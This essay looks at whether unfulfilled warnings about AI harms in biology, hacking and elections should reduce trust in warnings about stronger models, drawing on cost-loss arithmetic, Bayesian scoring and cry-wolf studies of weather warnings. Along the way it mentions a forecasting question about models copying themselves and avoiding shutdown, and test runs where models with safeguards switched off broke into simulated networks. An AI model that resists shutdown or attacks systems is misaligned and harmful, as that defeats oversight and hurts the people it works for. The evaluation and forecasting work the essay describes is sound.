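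Some people treat the lack of an AI-assisted biological attack as evidence that the warnings were wrong. It is very weak evidence, because such attacks were rare before AI. Suppose that serious attacks happen at random at an average rate of *λ* a year. The probability of seeing none in *t* years is then

*e*<sup>−*λt*</sup>.

If there was an average of one attack every ten years before AI, and AI left that rate unchanged, the probability of three years without an attack is about 74%. If AI doubled the rate, the probability is still about 55%. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should, after three quiet years, put the chance of a doubling at about 43%. Making the odds of a doubling 20 times lower would take 30 quiet years. The real rate is uncertain, but a lower one would make the quiet years even less informative. For the same reason, those years are no evidence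 that the safeguards on AI models work.

The uplift trials are much better evidence because researchers removed the models' safety filters. Beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial still mostly failed, so the filters cannot explain that result. By autumn 2026 Anthropic had judged that its best model could meaningfully help people with basic training. The warning that models would give real help therefore looks early rather than false, and there is now a risk for safeguards to prevent.

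Near misses are harder to use as evidence about AI than they were about Y2K. Anthropic's five cases of scientists whose work with Claude could have supported weapons development may have been near misses or legitimate research. Engineers could test for Y2K failures by turning a reactor's clock forward, but nobody can responsibly let a suspected weapons project continue to find out how far it would get.

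### Hacking

Researchers can test hacking more directly, by having a model attack a simulated network. The first forecasts warned of a capability that hardly existed. In an October 2023 paper on risks to 2025, the British government expected AI to make cyberattacks faster, more effective and larger in scale, but judged it unlikely that AI would fully automate hacking by 2025. President Biden's executive order, issued the same month, listed the ability to carry out powerful cyberattacks as one of the dangers that could put a model in its special category, but gave no date for when models might gain that ability.

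For some time, test results gave little support to the more alarming warnings about AI and hacking. OpenAI reported in its March 2023 system card for GPT-4 that the model was no better than existing tools at breaking into systems and worse at finding new weaknesses. In May 2024 the British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) published tests of several leading public models, some of which solved simple security puzzles meant for high-school students but struggled with university-level ones. That August, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o had solved 19% of the high-school puzzles it was tested on, none of the university-level ones and 1% of the professional ones.

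Events outside the laboratory looked much the same. In early 2024 the US government's cybersecurity agency expected AI to amplify existing risks to elections rather than introduce new ones. According to R Street, Iranian hackers obtained internal documents from the Trump campaign that year, but by familiar methods that work with or without AI. Attacks meant to knock election websites offline increased sharply, but improved defences kept the sites running. At the end of 2024, someone could reasonably have concluded that AI had changed little about hacking so far, but it would have been a mistake to infer that this would last.

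In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network. The institute's hardest network simulated a company with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded against it. On 1 December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that both of these newer OpenAI models had compromised it without human help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were fighting back, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Still, the result came about two and a half years after the institute found that public models struggled with university-level puzzles.

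The warning about capability was therefore early. The British forecast was also right about its own period, since the first of these successes came in 2026. People could tell an early warning from a false one by testing successive models on tasks hard enough to show progress. The puzzle scores of 2024 accurately measured weak models but could not show how good the next ones would be.

A model's success in breaking into a simulated network is limited evidence about harm, because the network has no security staff watching it and its owner loses nothing. Measuring harm requires counting real attacks that AI made possible. If there are few, it will again be unclear whether the warnings were wrong, early or heeded, since companies restrict what the public versions of their models will do and defenders can use AI too.

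Success at hacking also does not vindicate the other forecasts. A model can do an entire hacking task on a computer, find out at once whether an attempt worked, and try again with little effort. A beginner growing cells has to wait days to learn of a mistake, and a campaign with a perfect fake still has to get voters to watch it. Better models remove some of those obstacles, such as bad advice about which DNA to use, but they do not make cells grow faster or voters more attentive. Citing the hacking tests as proof that the biological or election forecasts were merely early is selective, as it would have been for a sceptic in 2024 to cite only the forecasts that had not come true.

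## Should a failed warning about today's models lower belief in warnings about stronger ones?

A warning can be worth acting on even if it is probably wrong. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and the harm it prevents would cost *L*. Anyone who takes the precaution pays *C* whatever happens. Anyone who skips it pays nothing if the harm stays away and *L* if it comes, which averages out at *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability of the harm. Taking the precaution is therefore cheaper on average if

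*p* > *C* / *L*.

Weather forecasters use this cost-loss rule to judge when a warning is worthwhile. It matches the earlier condition for a worthwhile safety rule when the safety rule removes the whole risk. If the loss is 100 times the cost of precaution, people should act on a 1% chance of harm. About 99 of every 100 warnings at that probability will be false alarms, so someone whose warnings never prove false is probably warning too rarely.

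*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. In its example, six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, by running to the hillside, and a wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each. Responding costs $60 and a wolf attack costs $600, so the boy should call if he thinks there is at least a 10% chance of a wolf, and up to nine in ten of his calls could be false alarms. The villagers in the fable stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

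The blogger who wanted to score people's predictions has applied the same arithmetic to AI. When people asked whether AI safety advocates had cried wolf about some earlier GPT model, the blogger knew of no such case, but came to think that rushing to say so did harm because it concedes that even one unfulfilled warning would be shameful. If people think they have only one chance to raise an alarm, they will save it for a danger that nobody can deny. In ten studies with 5,342 participants, *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found that people were reluctant to warn about unlikely but large disasters because they expected blame if nothing happened.

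A reader of the blogger's essay objected that the people who raise an alarm and the people who must respond may weigh the harm of a missed threat against the trouble of an alarm differently. A lost flock might be 100 times as bad for the shepherd as giving a warning, but only ten times as bad for a neighbour as getting out of bed. The shepherd is then right to call when the chance of a wolf is 1%, and the neighbour is right to ignore any chance below 10%. After twenty false alarms, nobody comes even if there is a wolf.

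This objection fits AI policy well. A company that holds back a model bears the cost in lost sales, while an epidemic would mostly hurt people who have nothing to do with the company. The company could apply the rule correctly to its own accounts and still refuse a precaution that is worth its cost to society as a whole. *The Problem of Prevention* (Benoît and Dubra, 2007) argues that elected officials also have an incentive to spend too little on preventing unlikely disasters, so governments may not correct this. The objection explains why people don't respond to a warning, but it doesn't prove that the warning was a mistake. A legislature can also change the ratio by paying for part of a precaution or by making companies liable for the harm.

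Other readers agreed that the public overreacts to false alarms but disagreed about what warners should do. One argument was that if people punish every warning that doesn't come true, warners have good reason to save their credibility for the worst danger. A defender of the essay answered that warners should criticise this overreaction instead of accepting it.

### When listeners lose patience

Roulston and Smith worked out how much a warner could gain by holding back. They imagined a forecaster who issues a warning whenever the probability of harm is above a threshold *w*. People act on a fraction *q* of the warnings, and they act less often if a low threshold has produced many false alarms:

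*q* = *w*<sup>*λ*</sup>.

The number *λ* measures how quickly people lose patience. If *λ* is 0, they act on every warning. If it is 1 and the forecaster warns at 30%, they act on 30% of warnings.

The table applies their formulas to a loss 100 times the cost, with forecasts spread evenly between 0% and 100%. It shows the average cost as a share of *L*. That share would be 50% if nobody ever gave a warning.

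| Listeners | Warnings acted on if the threshold is 1% | Average cost | Best threshold | Warnings acted on at that threshold | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never lose patience (*λ* = 0) | 100% | 1% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Lose some patience (*λ* = 0.2) | 40% | 30% | About 30% | 79% | 15% |
| Lose patience quickly (*λ* = 1) | 1% | 50% | 58% | 58% | 31% |

For listeners who lose some patience, the best threshold is thirty times what the cost-loss rule recommends, and using it halves the average cost. The 58% in the last row is close to the 60% that the Met Office, Britain's weather service, was using for its early warnings of severe weather.

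These figures come from a case where confident forecasts are common. Roulston and Smith also considered rare events, for which a forecaster can almost never give a high probability. If listeners are also very impatient, a higher threshold reduces the average cost by less than 5%, because they respond only to near-certain forecasts and there are hardly any. A warning about an AI catastrophe is much closer to the rare-event case, so keeping quiet to save credibility would gain the warner little. Roulston and Smith also chose their formula for patience for convenience, and wrote that the true relationship is poorly understood.

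They advised forecasters to give the probability. A forecaster who just shouts "wolf" has already assumed how much a response costs everyone and how many false alarms they will tolerate. If the forecaster says "5%" instead, the shepherd, whose cost of responding is 1/100 of the loss from an attack, should respond, and the neighbour, whose cost is 1/10 of the loss, should not. *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) cites earlier studies in which people made better decisions with numerical risks than with a single best guess, though they still got less out of the numbers than they could have.

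In Kat Woods's *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the boy gives a probability, but the villagers still stop coming. A commenter pointed out that he might be saying every day that there is a 5% chance of a wolf that evening, in which case villagers who panic have misunderstood him. Or he might be announcing that a wolf is in the village whenever he thinks the chance is above 5%, in which case they would ignore him as people ignore an oversensitive car alarm. Some AI warnings leave it unclear which of these the speaker is doing. When Amodei told the Senate of "a substantial risk", he might have meant 5% or 50%, and a quiet few years would count much more against a 50% warning than a 5% one.

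### Scoring a warner

To score a warner, compare what they said with what a sceptic said. Suppose the warner gives a harm a 5% chance each year and the sceptic gives it 0.5%. If a year passes without the harm, the warner had given that outcome a probability of 0.95 and the sceptic 0.995. The likelihood ratio is the first number divided by the second, or about 0.955, and it measures how strongly the outcome favours the warner. A ratio below 1 favours the sceptic. After ten quiet years it is

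(0.95 / 0.995)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.63.

Someone who initially thought the two equally likely to be right would now give the warner a 39% chance, which is a small loss of credibility for ten false alarms in a row.

If someone warned of a 50% chance of harm each year, three years without that harm give a likelihood ratio of 0.13 and lower the probability that the warning was right from 50% to 11%. It would take about 45 such years to lower the probability of a 5% annual warning by the same amount.

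Scores can also recover. A year in which the harm happens multiplies the cautious warner's ratio by 0.05 / 0.005, or 10. If that year came after the ten quiet ones, the ratio would be 6.3 in the warner's favour. A critic who counts false alarms but not hits will miss this.

Precautions affect how a warning should be scored. If the warner gave a 5% chance of harm without safeguards and 1% with them, and companies then adopted the safeguards, the fair number is 1%. Ten years without the harm then give a ratio of 0.95, which is almost no evidence against the warner. This is why it mattered that news reports dropped the condition about guardrails from Amodei's testimony. Adjusting for precautions also gives warners an easy excuse, so they should have to state the condition beforehand.

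The political scientist Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, objects that such warners can never lose. If someone gives AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade and everybody survives, the warner can claim to have been 90% right. He is correct that the penalty for a single forecast is tiny. Survival would multiply the odds favouring the warner's forecast over that of a sceptic who said 0.1% by about 0.90. The quiet decade counts slightly for the sceptic, so the warner can't call it a success, but it doesn't refute the warning either.

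Extinction warnings are also hard to assess because nobody would be left to record that they had been right, so a forecaster's record on them could only get worse. A useful record must therefore come from smaller claims along the way, such as what models will be able to do by a certain year. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) asks forecasters to state their assumptions and explain which observations would change their estimates. Without that, a forecaster whose predicted danger lies entirely in the future can keep a perfect record through any number of years without harm.

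### From one claim to the next

The likelihood ratio applies when a warner repeats the same forecast. But warners usually make a different claim about stronger models than about today's, so a null result for today's models does not directly test the claim about stronger ones. It can still lower belief in that claim if both claims depend on the same judgement.

In an example with invented numbers, a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the warner's judgement about AI is sound. If it is, the chance that a later, stronger model will be dangerous is 30%. If not, the listener falls back on an estimate of 5%. The listener's overall estimate is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5%, or 17.5%.

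Then a study of today's models finds no significant effect. The warner had thought that an effect was possible but might be hard to detect, so the probability of this null result was 0.6 if the judgement is sound and 0.9 if it is not. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, the chance that the warner's judgement is sound becomes

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.4.

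The estimate of later danger is now 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5%, or 15%. It has fallen by only a seventh.

If the warner had instead been nearly sure that the study would find a large effect, the probability of a null result given sound judgement would have been only 0.1. The same calculation then puts the chance of sound judgement at 0.1 and the estimate of later danger at 7.5%. The two cases differ only in how confidently the warner spoke before the study.

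| | Chance that the judgement is sound | Estimate of later danger |
|---|---|---|
| Before the study | 50% | 17.5% |
| Null result, after a cautious claim | 40% | 15% |
| Null result, after a near-certain claim | 10% | 7.5% |

However badly the warner does, the listener's estimate cannot fall below the 5% it would be without the warner, because learning that someone's judgement is worthless is not evidence that the danger is absent.

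Whether the revision changes a decision depends on the cost of the precaution. If the precaution costs 1% of the loss it would prevent, people should take it on any estimate in the table. If it costs 10%, they should take it if the estimate is 17.5% or 15%, but not if it is 7.5%.

The 2025 laboratory trial with novices provides real values for part of the calculation. It had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the probability of a null result was 64% if AI doubled the odds and about 95% if AI made no difference. If a sound warner would have expected a doubling, the same invented starting figures again put the estimate of later danger at about 15%. If a sound warner would have expected a tripling, which the trial was more likely to detect, the estimate is between 10% and 11%. These estimates leave out the trial's weaker signs that AI helped people to get started,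 which should raise them a little. After the trial, real forecasters cut their estimate of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%, a proportional reduction between those in the two cases above.

The calculation also assumes that a study can lower belief in the danger only by lowering trust in the warner, but a study can be direct evidence about the danger too. If the trial had revealed an obstacle that no AI model could remove, even a listener who fully trusted the warner should lower the 30%. Lowering it to 25% would reduce the cautious warner's 15% to 13%.

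### Why people start with different amounts of trust

The listener in the example started with a 50% chance that the warner was sound, but real listeners differ. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) describes a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson in which a listener revises belief in a claim and trust in its source at the same moment. Let *P* be how likely the listener thought the claim was, and *τ* the chance that the source is right. After hearing the claim, the listener should believe it with probability

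*τP* / (*τP* + (1 − *τ*)(1 − *P*)).

If a listener expects a source to be right 70% of the time, and the source makes a claim the listener thought 10% likely, the listener's belief in the claim rises to 21%. But in the model, the listener's trust in the source also falls, to about 66% if the 70% is as firm as ten earlier observations would make it. Trust falls because a source who says something improbable is more likely to be unreliable. If the listener had already thought the claim 90% likely, trust would rise to about 72%.

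Hearing the same warning can widen the gap between a sceptic's and a believer's trust in the speaker before anyone has tested the warning, even if both reason correctly. They will then disagree about how much a null result should matter, because they will start with different estimates of how likely the speaker is to be reliable.

### Different models and different mechanisms

Some people think a failed warning about today's models should cast little doubt on warnings about stronger ones, because a study tests particular models on particular tasks. For example, no one could have ruled out the hacking successes of 2026 from the weak scores of 2024.

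The mechanisms also differ. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* distinguishes several ways future AI could raise the risk of a biological attack. AI might help someone identify a virus capable of causing an epidemic, coach a beginner in the laboratory skills needed to make one, or help plan the attack, including how to get past the checks on DNA orders and avoid the police. The laboratory trial tested coaching, and the RAND exercise tested planning, but with chatbots from 2023. Neither provides much evidence about whether AI could help identify viruses that could cause an epidemic.

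The kind of AI system people use may also change. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects people to send biological questions to AI agents, which will call on specialised biology programs and explain the results in plain language. The novices in Boston mostly asked a chatbot for advice.

This argument implies that a null result was nearly as likely if the warner's judgement is sound as if it is not. If those probabilities are 0.85 and 0.9, the estimate of later danger falls only from 17.5% to about 17%. That small reduction is right for a warner who had spoken only about later systems or other mechanisms, but not for one who had claimed that the models in the study would provide a large uplift.

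The mechanisms are also less separate than they look in a list. Someone who uses AI to identify a dangerous virus must still get hold of it or make it. If beginners fail at the laboratory work even with good advice, that protects against several of GovAI's mechanisms at once. Better models can correct bad advice like that in the DNA task, but any obstacle that remains will apply to stronger models too.

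Another argument that a failed warning about today's models should do little to lower belief in warnings about stronger ones is that people's accuracy on short-term questions poorly predicts their views about long-term ones. In 2022 a tournament gathered forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts on dangers to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* examines the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. The participants who had forecast most accurately were about as worried about the long-term risks as the others, with every correlation close to zero.

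If accuracy on near-term questions is such weak evidence about whose view of the next 75 years is right, one missed forecast can hardly be strong evidence. But the 38 questions ranged from the price of hydrogen to mathematics benchmarks, and accuracy differed little between the groups taking part, so they were a weak test of anybody's judgement about AI in particular. The absence of a correlation also means that a good short-term record would be no reason to trust someone who warns of catastrophe.

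In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks to look for questions, answerable by 2030, that would most change their minds. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

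However, small average changes can hide large individual ones. To illustrate how informative such questions were, the institute described a worried person with an estimate of 25% who sees a 20% chance of some reassuring discovery. The estimate would fall to 6.2% if the discovery came and rise to 29.7% if it did not. The worried group also said that a negative answer to the METR question would make them less worried, because AI would have improved for years without those abilities appearing. So the people who feared AI most accepted that earlier evidence could change their view of later dangers, but they thought most of the available evidence was weak.

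### The same people and the same reasoning

People who think a failed warning should cast much doubt on warnings about stronger models start by questioning the people who give them. The science writer Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that people who work in AI are not gurus, that most of their predictions have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. An insider's commercial interest is a fair reason for caution. But those predictions cover very different questions, and people can be good at answering one kind and bad at another.

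Superforecasters and experts in the tournament both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, who are generally less worried about AI, were further off. In July 2025 AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a probability of only 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

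Superforecasters predicted the results of the laboratory trial better than the experts did. The groups were small and the people were not all the same, so this is only weak evidence, but it agrees with the record on elections and hacking. People have tended to underestimate how fast models improve and overestimate how readily a better model leads to harm outside the test.

The failed forecasts about beginners and biological weapons, and about deepfakes deciding elections, went wrong in inferring what people would manage to do with a model from what the model could do. Warnings that stronger models will cause an outbreak rely on the same inference, so they deserve less belief than they did in 2023 unless they come with an explanation of what has changed. Warnings that stronger models will have some new ability don't rely on it, and their record is much better.

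A failed warning also counts against the method used to reach it. In the trial, a model's written test results were a poor guide to how much it would help a beginner in the laboratory. If someone uses the same method to make a claim about next year's model, the earlier failure counts almost in full against that claim, even though the model is different. The failure in biology counts less against warnings about hacking, because hacking tests are much closer to the real task.

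Mueller looks beyond AI and lists a century of confident predictions of doom, including a British prime minister's claim that the next war would wipe out European civilisation and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau's 1979 statement that nobody could prevent a nuclear world war. These people's mistakes are not evidence about whether a particular AI researcher has sound judgment, but they are a reason to give any prediction of this type a low probability before hearing the argument for it. The list is biased, though, because nobody could have compiled one that included a correct prediction of the end of humanity. Fear of some of the disasters may also have helped to prevent them, and Mueller himself agrees that societies can restrain a dangerous invention once they decide to.

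The essayist who searched for failed predictions of AI catastrophe also looked into earlier scares about technology and found them poor comparisons. Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains could drive passengers mad, but the essayist found nobody who had argued that trains would end the world. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he feared it would create a black hole, and physicists agreed that he was wrong. AI is different in that many of the leading experts are worried, although Morgenthau was an expert too.

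The best reason for a failed warning about today's models to cast a lot of doubt on warnings about stronger ones is that people often blur the two. In the comments on 1a3orn's audit, *Propaganda or Science*, one reader complained about "rhetorical equivocation" between existing and future systems. Even a careful speaker who means only future models may cite an experiment on a current one as evidence of the danger.

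If finding an effect would raise the estimate of later danger, finding none must lower it. In the example with the cautious warner, there was a 25% chance beforehand that the study would find an effect, which would have raised the estimate from 17.5% to 25%. The null result lowered it to 15%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two results average 17.5%, as they must, or the listener could have revised the estimate without waiting for the study. So someone who would have cited a large uplift in 2025 as evidence about the models of 2030 has to accept that its absence is some evidence too. Someone who says the trial was irrelevant to later models must also give up the 2023 experiments as support for the warning. Likewise, sceptics who treat the trial with beginners as a reason to doubt warnings about stronger models should have been ready to become more worried if 13 of the 77 people with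 AI had finished.

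## Does a false alarm make people ignore the next warning?

A careful listener would trust a warner less after a false alarm, by an amount that depends on how confident the warner had been. Real listeners may react much more strongly, or not at all. Researchers have looked for a cry-wolf effect, a weaker response to warnings after false alarms, for more than forty years, mostly in laboratories and storm-prone areas.

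The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described some of the earliest experiments on false alarms in *Cry Wolf* (1984). Participants heard three successive warnings that an electric shock was coming and had three minutes to protect themselves. False alarms weakened both their fear and their efforts to protect themselves. Most of the people who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began, and Breznitz suspected that the timing of this decision explained how fear and protection were connected. People who decide that early have little to go on except whether previous warnings were accurate.

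Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, gave 138 students alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. This line of research found that people respond to alarms roughly in proportion to how likely they think the danger is. This is a poor strategy when all the alarms look the same. If a 25% chance of danger is worth acting on, it is worth acting on every time, and someone who responds to only one alarm in four will miss most of the real ones.

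### Sixty nights on icy roads

Jared LeClerc, a psychologist at the University of Washington, had students play a game in which they managed a town's roads in winter. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, reports that in one version a computer program recommended salting the roads on 42 of 60 nights, and on 25 of those nights the temperature stayed above freezing. On average, students gave up on the program's advice after only three nights.

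LeClerc then tested whether fewer false alarms would help. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. For some students the program recommended salting once the chance of freezing reached 10%, and for others once it reached 20%, 30% or 40%. Some students saw only the recommendation, and others also saw the probability of freezing. A control group saw only the forecast temperature. He analysed the decisions of 354 students and judged each by its expected cost, regardless of whether the roads froze.

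| Chance of freezing at which the program recommended salt | Recommendations that were false alarms | Expected cost per night, recommendation only | Expected cost per night, recommendation and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), the recommendations with the most false alarms did not help students who saw no probability. Their expected cost was $1,084, the same as the control group's. Across all groups, students trusted the program more when it gave fewer false alarms. But raising the threshold from 20% to 30%, the kind of change Roulston and Smith had proposed for impatient listeners, made no significant difference to students' decisions, their trust or how often they followed the advice.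 Telling them the probability cut the expected cost by $59 a night and made them more likely to follow the advice.

The false alarm rates ranged only from 53% to 68%, so the experiment can't show what would happen if warnings went from usually wrong to usually right. Decisions stopped improving at the 40% threshold. LeClerc suggests this was because the program had begun to miss freezing nights.

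Stating a probability can make people less likely to act on a warning. In earlier experiments, salting roads was worthwhile once the chance of freezing reached 17%. But when the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature, apparently because they thought a chance of around 20% was safe. Many warnings about AI catastrophe give probabilities below 20%, so stating them may gain people's trust without getting them to act.

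### Hurricanes and tornadoes

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for two hurricanes, Bertha and then Fran, but both came ashore in North Carolina. *Crying Wolf: Repeat Response to Hurricane Evacuation Warnings* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) reports that, of 271 residents of two South Carolina resort towns interviewed less than two weeks after Fran, 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, the stronger storm. The first false alarm did not stop people leaving the second time, although even more might have left if Bertha had hit them.

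About three-quarters of the residents either left for both Bertha and Fran or stayed for both. When the interviewers asked whether they would leave for another hurricane, 21% said no, but only a few of those mentioned false alarms. The most common reason was that their home was safe, or at least safer than anywhere else. Of those who said no, 81% had stayed for both hurricanes. Dow and Cutter concluded that false alarms had played only a minor part in people's decisions.

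They also thought officials had lost credibility. Asked for their most reliable source of information, 15% to 18% of residents named the Weather Channel and 6% to 8% named the governor's office. But nobody had interviewed these residents before Bertha, so the survey cannot show whether their trust in officials had fallen.

Tornado warnings give researchers far more false alarms to study, because about three in four American warnings are false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the United States with different false alarm ratios (the share of warnings with no tornado), using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical distance from the average), tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. These estimates account for how strong and frequent the tornadoes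 were and how early the warnings came.

This is the most worrying result in the research because it is based on deaths rather than on what people say they would do. But it compares different places, and those with many false alarms may be more dangerous for reasons the calculation did not account for.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no pattern of false alarms leading people to ignore later warnings, based on what people said they had done. They combined four 2016 surveys of 4,162 adults in 12 southeastern states with five years of warning records for each person's county. On average, people estimated that 39% of the tornado warnings in their area were false. The true figure was about 87%, and roughly 30% of the participants lived in counties where every warning had been false. The perceived and actual ratios were almost uncorrelated (about 0.01).

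The real false alarm ratio did not predict whether people had taken shelter or other precautions after a warning. The perceived ratio did, but contrary to the fable, each extra percentage point of perceived false alarms was associated with slightly under 1% higher odds that someone had taken precautions. False alarms probably don't make people more careful. People who take shelter may remember more clearly that no tornado came.

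Lim and colleagues also asked how people would react to a false alarm. About 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, while 44% agreed that they would be more critical of it. People also reported more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. These answers are about an imagined future, and people may like to think of themselves as prudent. The surveys were also unlikely to detect an effect of the actual false alarm ratio, because it was very high nearly everywhere.

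### Why the findings disagree

Experts draw different lessons from this research. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) concludes that warnings about hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time, but Lim and colleagues think worries about a complacent public may be overblown.

Part of the explanation is that people outside a laboratory often don't know how many warnings were false. LeClerc's students made decisions for 60 simulated nights in one sitting and learned the result of each. The counties that Lim and colleagues studied had averaged about 13 tornado warnings in five years, or about one every five months. A resident may never hear whether a tornado touched down at the other end of the county.

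People also count false alarms differently from the weather service. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed 804 people in counties that had received tornado warnings. Some regarded a tornado that changed direction as a near miss, whereas the weather service counts a warning as a false alarm if the tornado occurs outside the warned area. The survey found no link between a county's actual false alarm ratio and the ratio people perceived. Lim and colleagues later found none either. Yet people in counties with a higher actual ratio were less likely to have taken protective action.

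It is hard to see how false alarms that people don't notice could change their behaviour. People may form a habit of ignoring warnings without keeping count of the false ones, or the counties may differ in some other way. The existing studies cannot separate these explanations.

The burden of responding matters too. Spending half an hour in an inside room is a small burden for a family, so even someone who knew that 87% of warnings were false would be right to shelter whenever that burden was less than 13% of the loss it could prevent. Leaving the coast is much harder. Hilton Head, one of the two towns Dow and Cutter visited, has a single road out, and a traffic jam during the Bertha evacuation led some residents to wait and then stay. In LeClerc's game, every unnecessary salting took $1,000 from the student's balance.

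One would expect false alarms to do the most damage where precautions are expensive. Dow and Cutter's results do not fit this neatly, because they found little effect even though evacuation is expensive. But the residents they studied could watch the storm's track on television and judge the danger for themselves. Few people can check a warning about AI this way.

A false alarm is expensive for a company that delayed a new model because of it, but costs nothing to a voter who told a pollster that AI needs more regulation. If the cost of false alarms has the same effect here as it seems to have in the salting game, companies will lose patience with AI warnings long before the public does.

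Failing to warn can also damage credibility. Lim and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Ripberger and co-workers in which missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service, just as false alarms did.

### When experts predict a catastrophe

Some tornado warnings come true, and those hits help to keep people's trust. Warnings that AI or climate change will end civilisation cannot build up a similar mix of hits and misses. *Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) makes this point about forecasts of climate catastrophe. People can observe these forecasts only when they fail, so the ones whose dates have passed are all failures.

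Rode and Fischbeck reviewed a set of forecasts of disaster and found that the ones that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online. Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other people did. The public is therefore likely to see the most confident forecasts, which lose the most credibility when the predicted harm does not appear. Rode and Fischbeck also argue that scientists who try to appear unanimous may make the danger seem more serious but become less credible themselves. The study did not test whether readers stopped believing later forecasts.

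An earthquake prediction for December 1990 came closer to such a test. Iben Browning, a self-described climatologist, gave a 50-50 chance of a large earthquake around 3 December along the New Madrid fault in the central United States, but none occurred. Spence, Herrmann and colleagues reproduce a newspaper advertisement for videos of an interview with him, one of which came with a report for $99, in *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake*. Farley, who surveyed the region four times before and after the date, describes a mixture of preparation and panic.

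Major and Atwood (1997), in *Changes in media credibility when a predicted disaster doesn't happen*, studied how people judged news reports about an earthquake prediction that failed. Some people found the reports less believable than before, some found them more believable, and others did not change their minds, so an average across all three groups would hide most of the changes.

The American swine flu campaign of 1976 is the best-known case of a government acting on an expert warning of a catastrophe that did not come. Early that year, a new influenza virus infected about 200 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Most cases were mild. But survivors of the 1918 pandemic carried antibodies to the virus, according to *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, whose author directed the government's infectious disease institute at the time. Officials thought the 1918 virus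 might have returned.

F. David Mathews, the health secretary, projected that a million Americans would die unless the government acted, according to Christopher Klein's article for History.com. The government decided to vaccinate the whole country. Officials stopped the campaign after ten weeks, when more than 40 million people, about a fifth of the population, had received the vaccine. By then doctors had reported cases of a rare side effect, and there was still no pandemic. The vaccine cannot explain why there was no pandemic, because the virus did not spread in countries that had vaccinated nobody.

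Historians quoted by UPI (2009) said the episode caused a lasting public backlash against mass vaccination. If so, it is the clearest historical example of a false alarm making people less willing to take a precaution. But the government's vaccine also seemed to have harmed some people, which alone could have caused a backlash. People might have lost much less trust if the campaign had merely proved unnecessary.

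The polls do not show how much the failed forecast mattered. Marist Poll reports that 53% of Americans planned to get the vaccine in August 1976, before the campaign began, and that few people were getting flu vaccinations in 1979. Most Americans had not had flu vaccinations before 1976 either, so the low rate in 1979 may not have been a reaction to the swine flu campaign.

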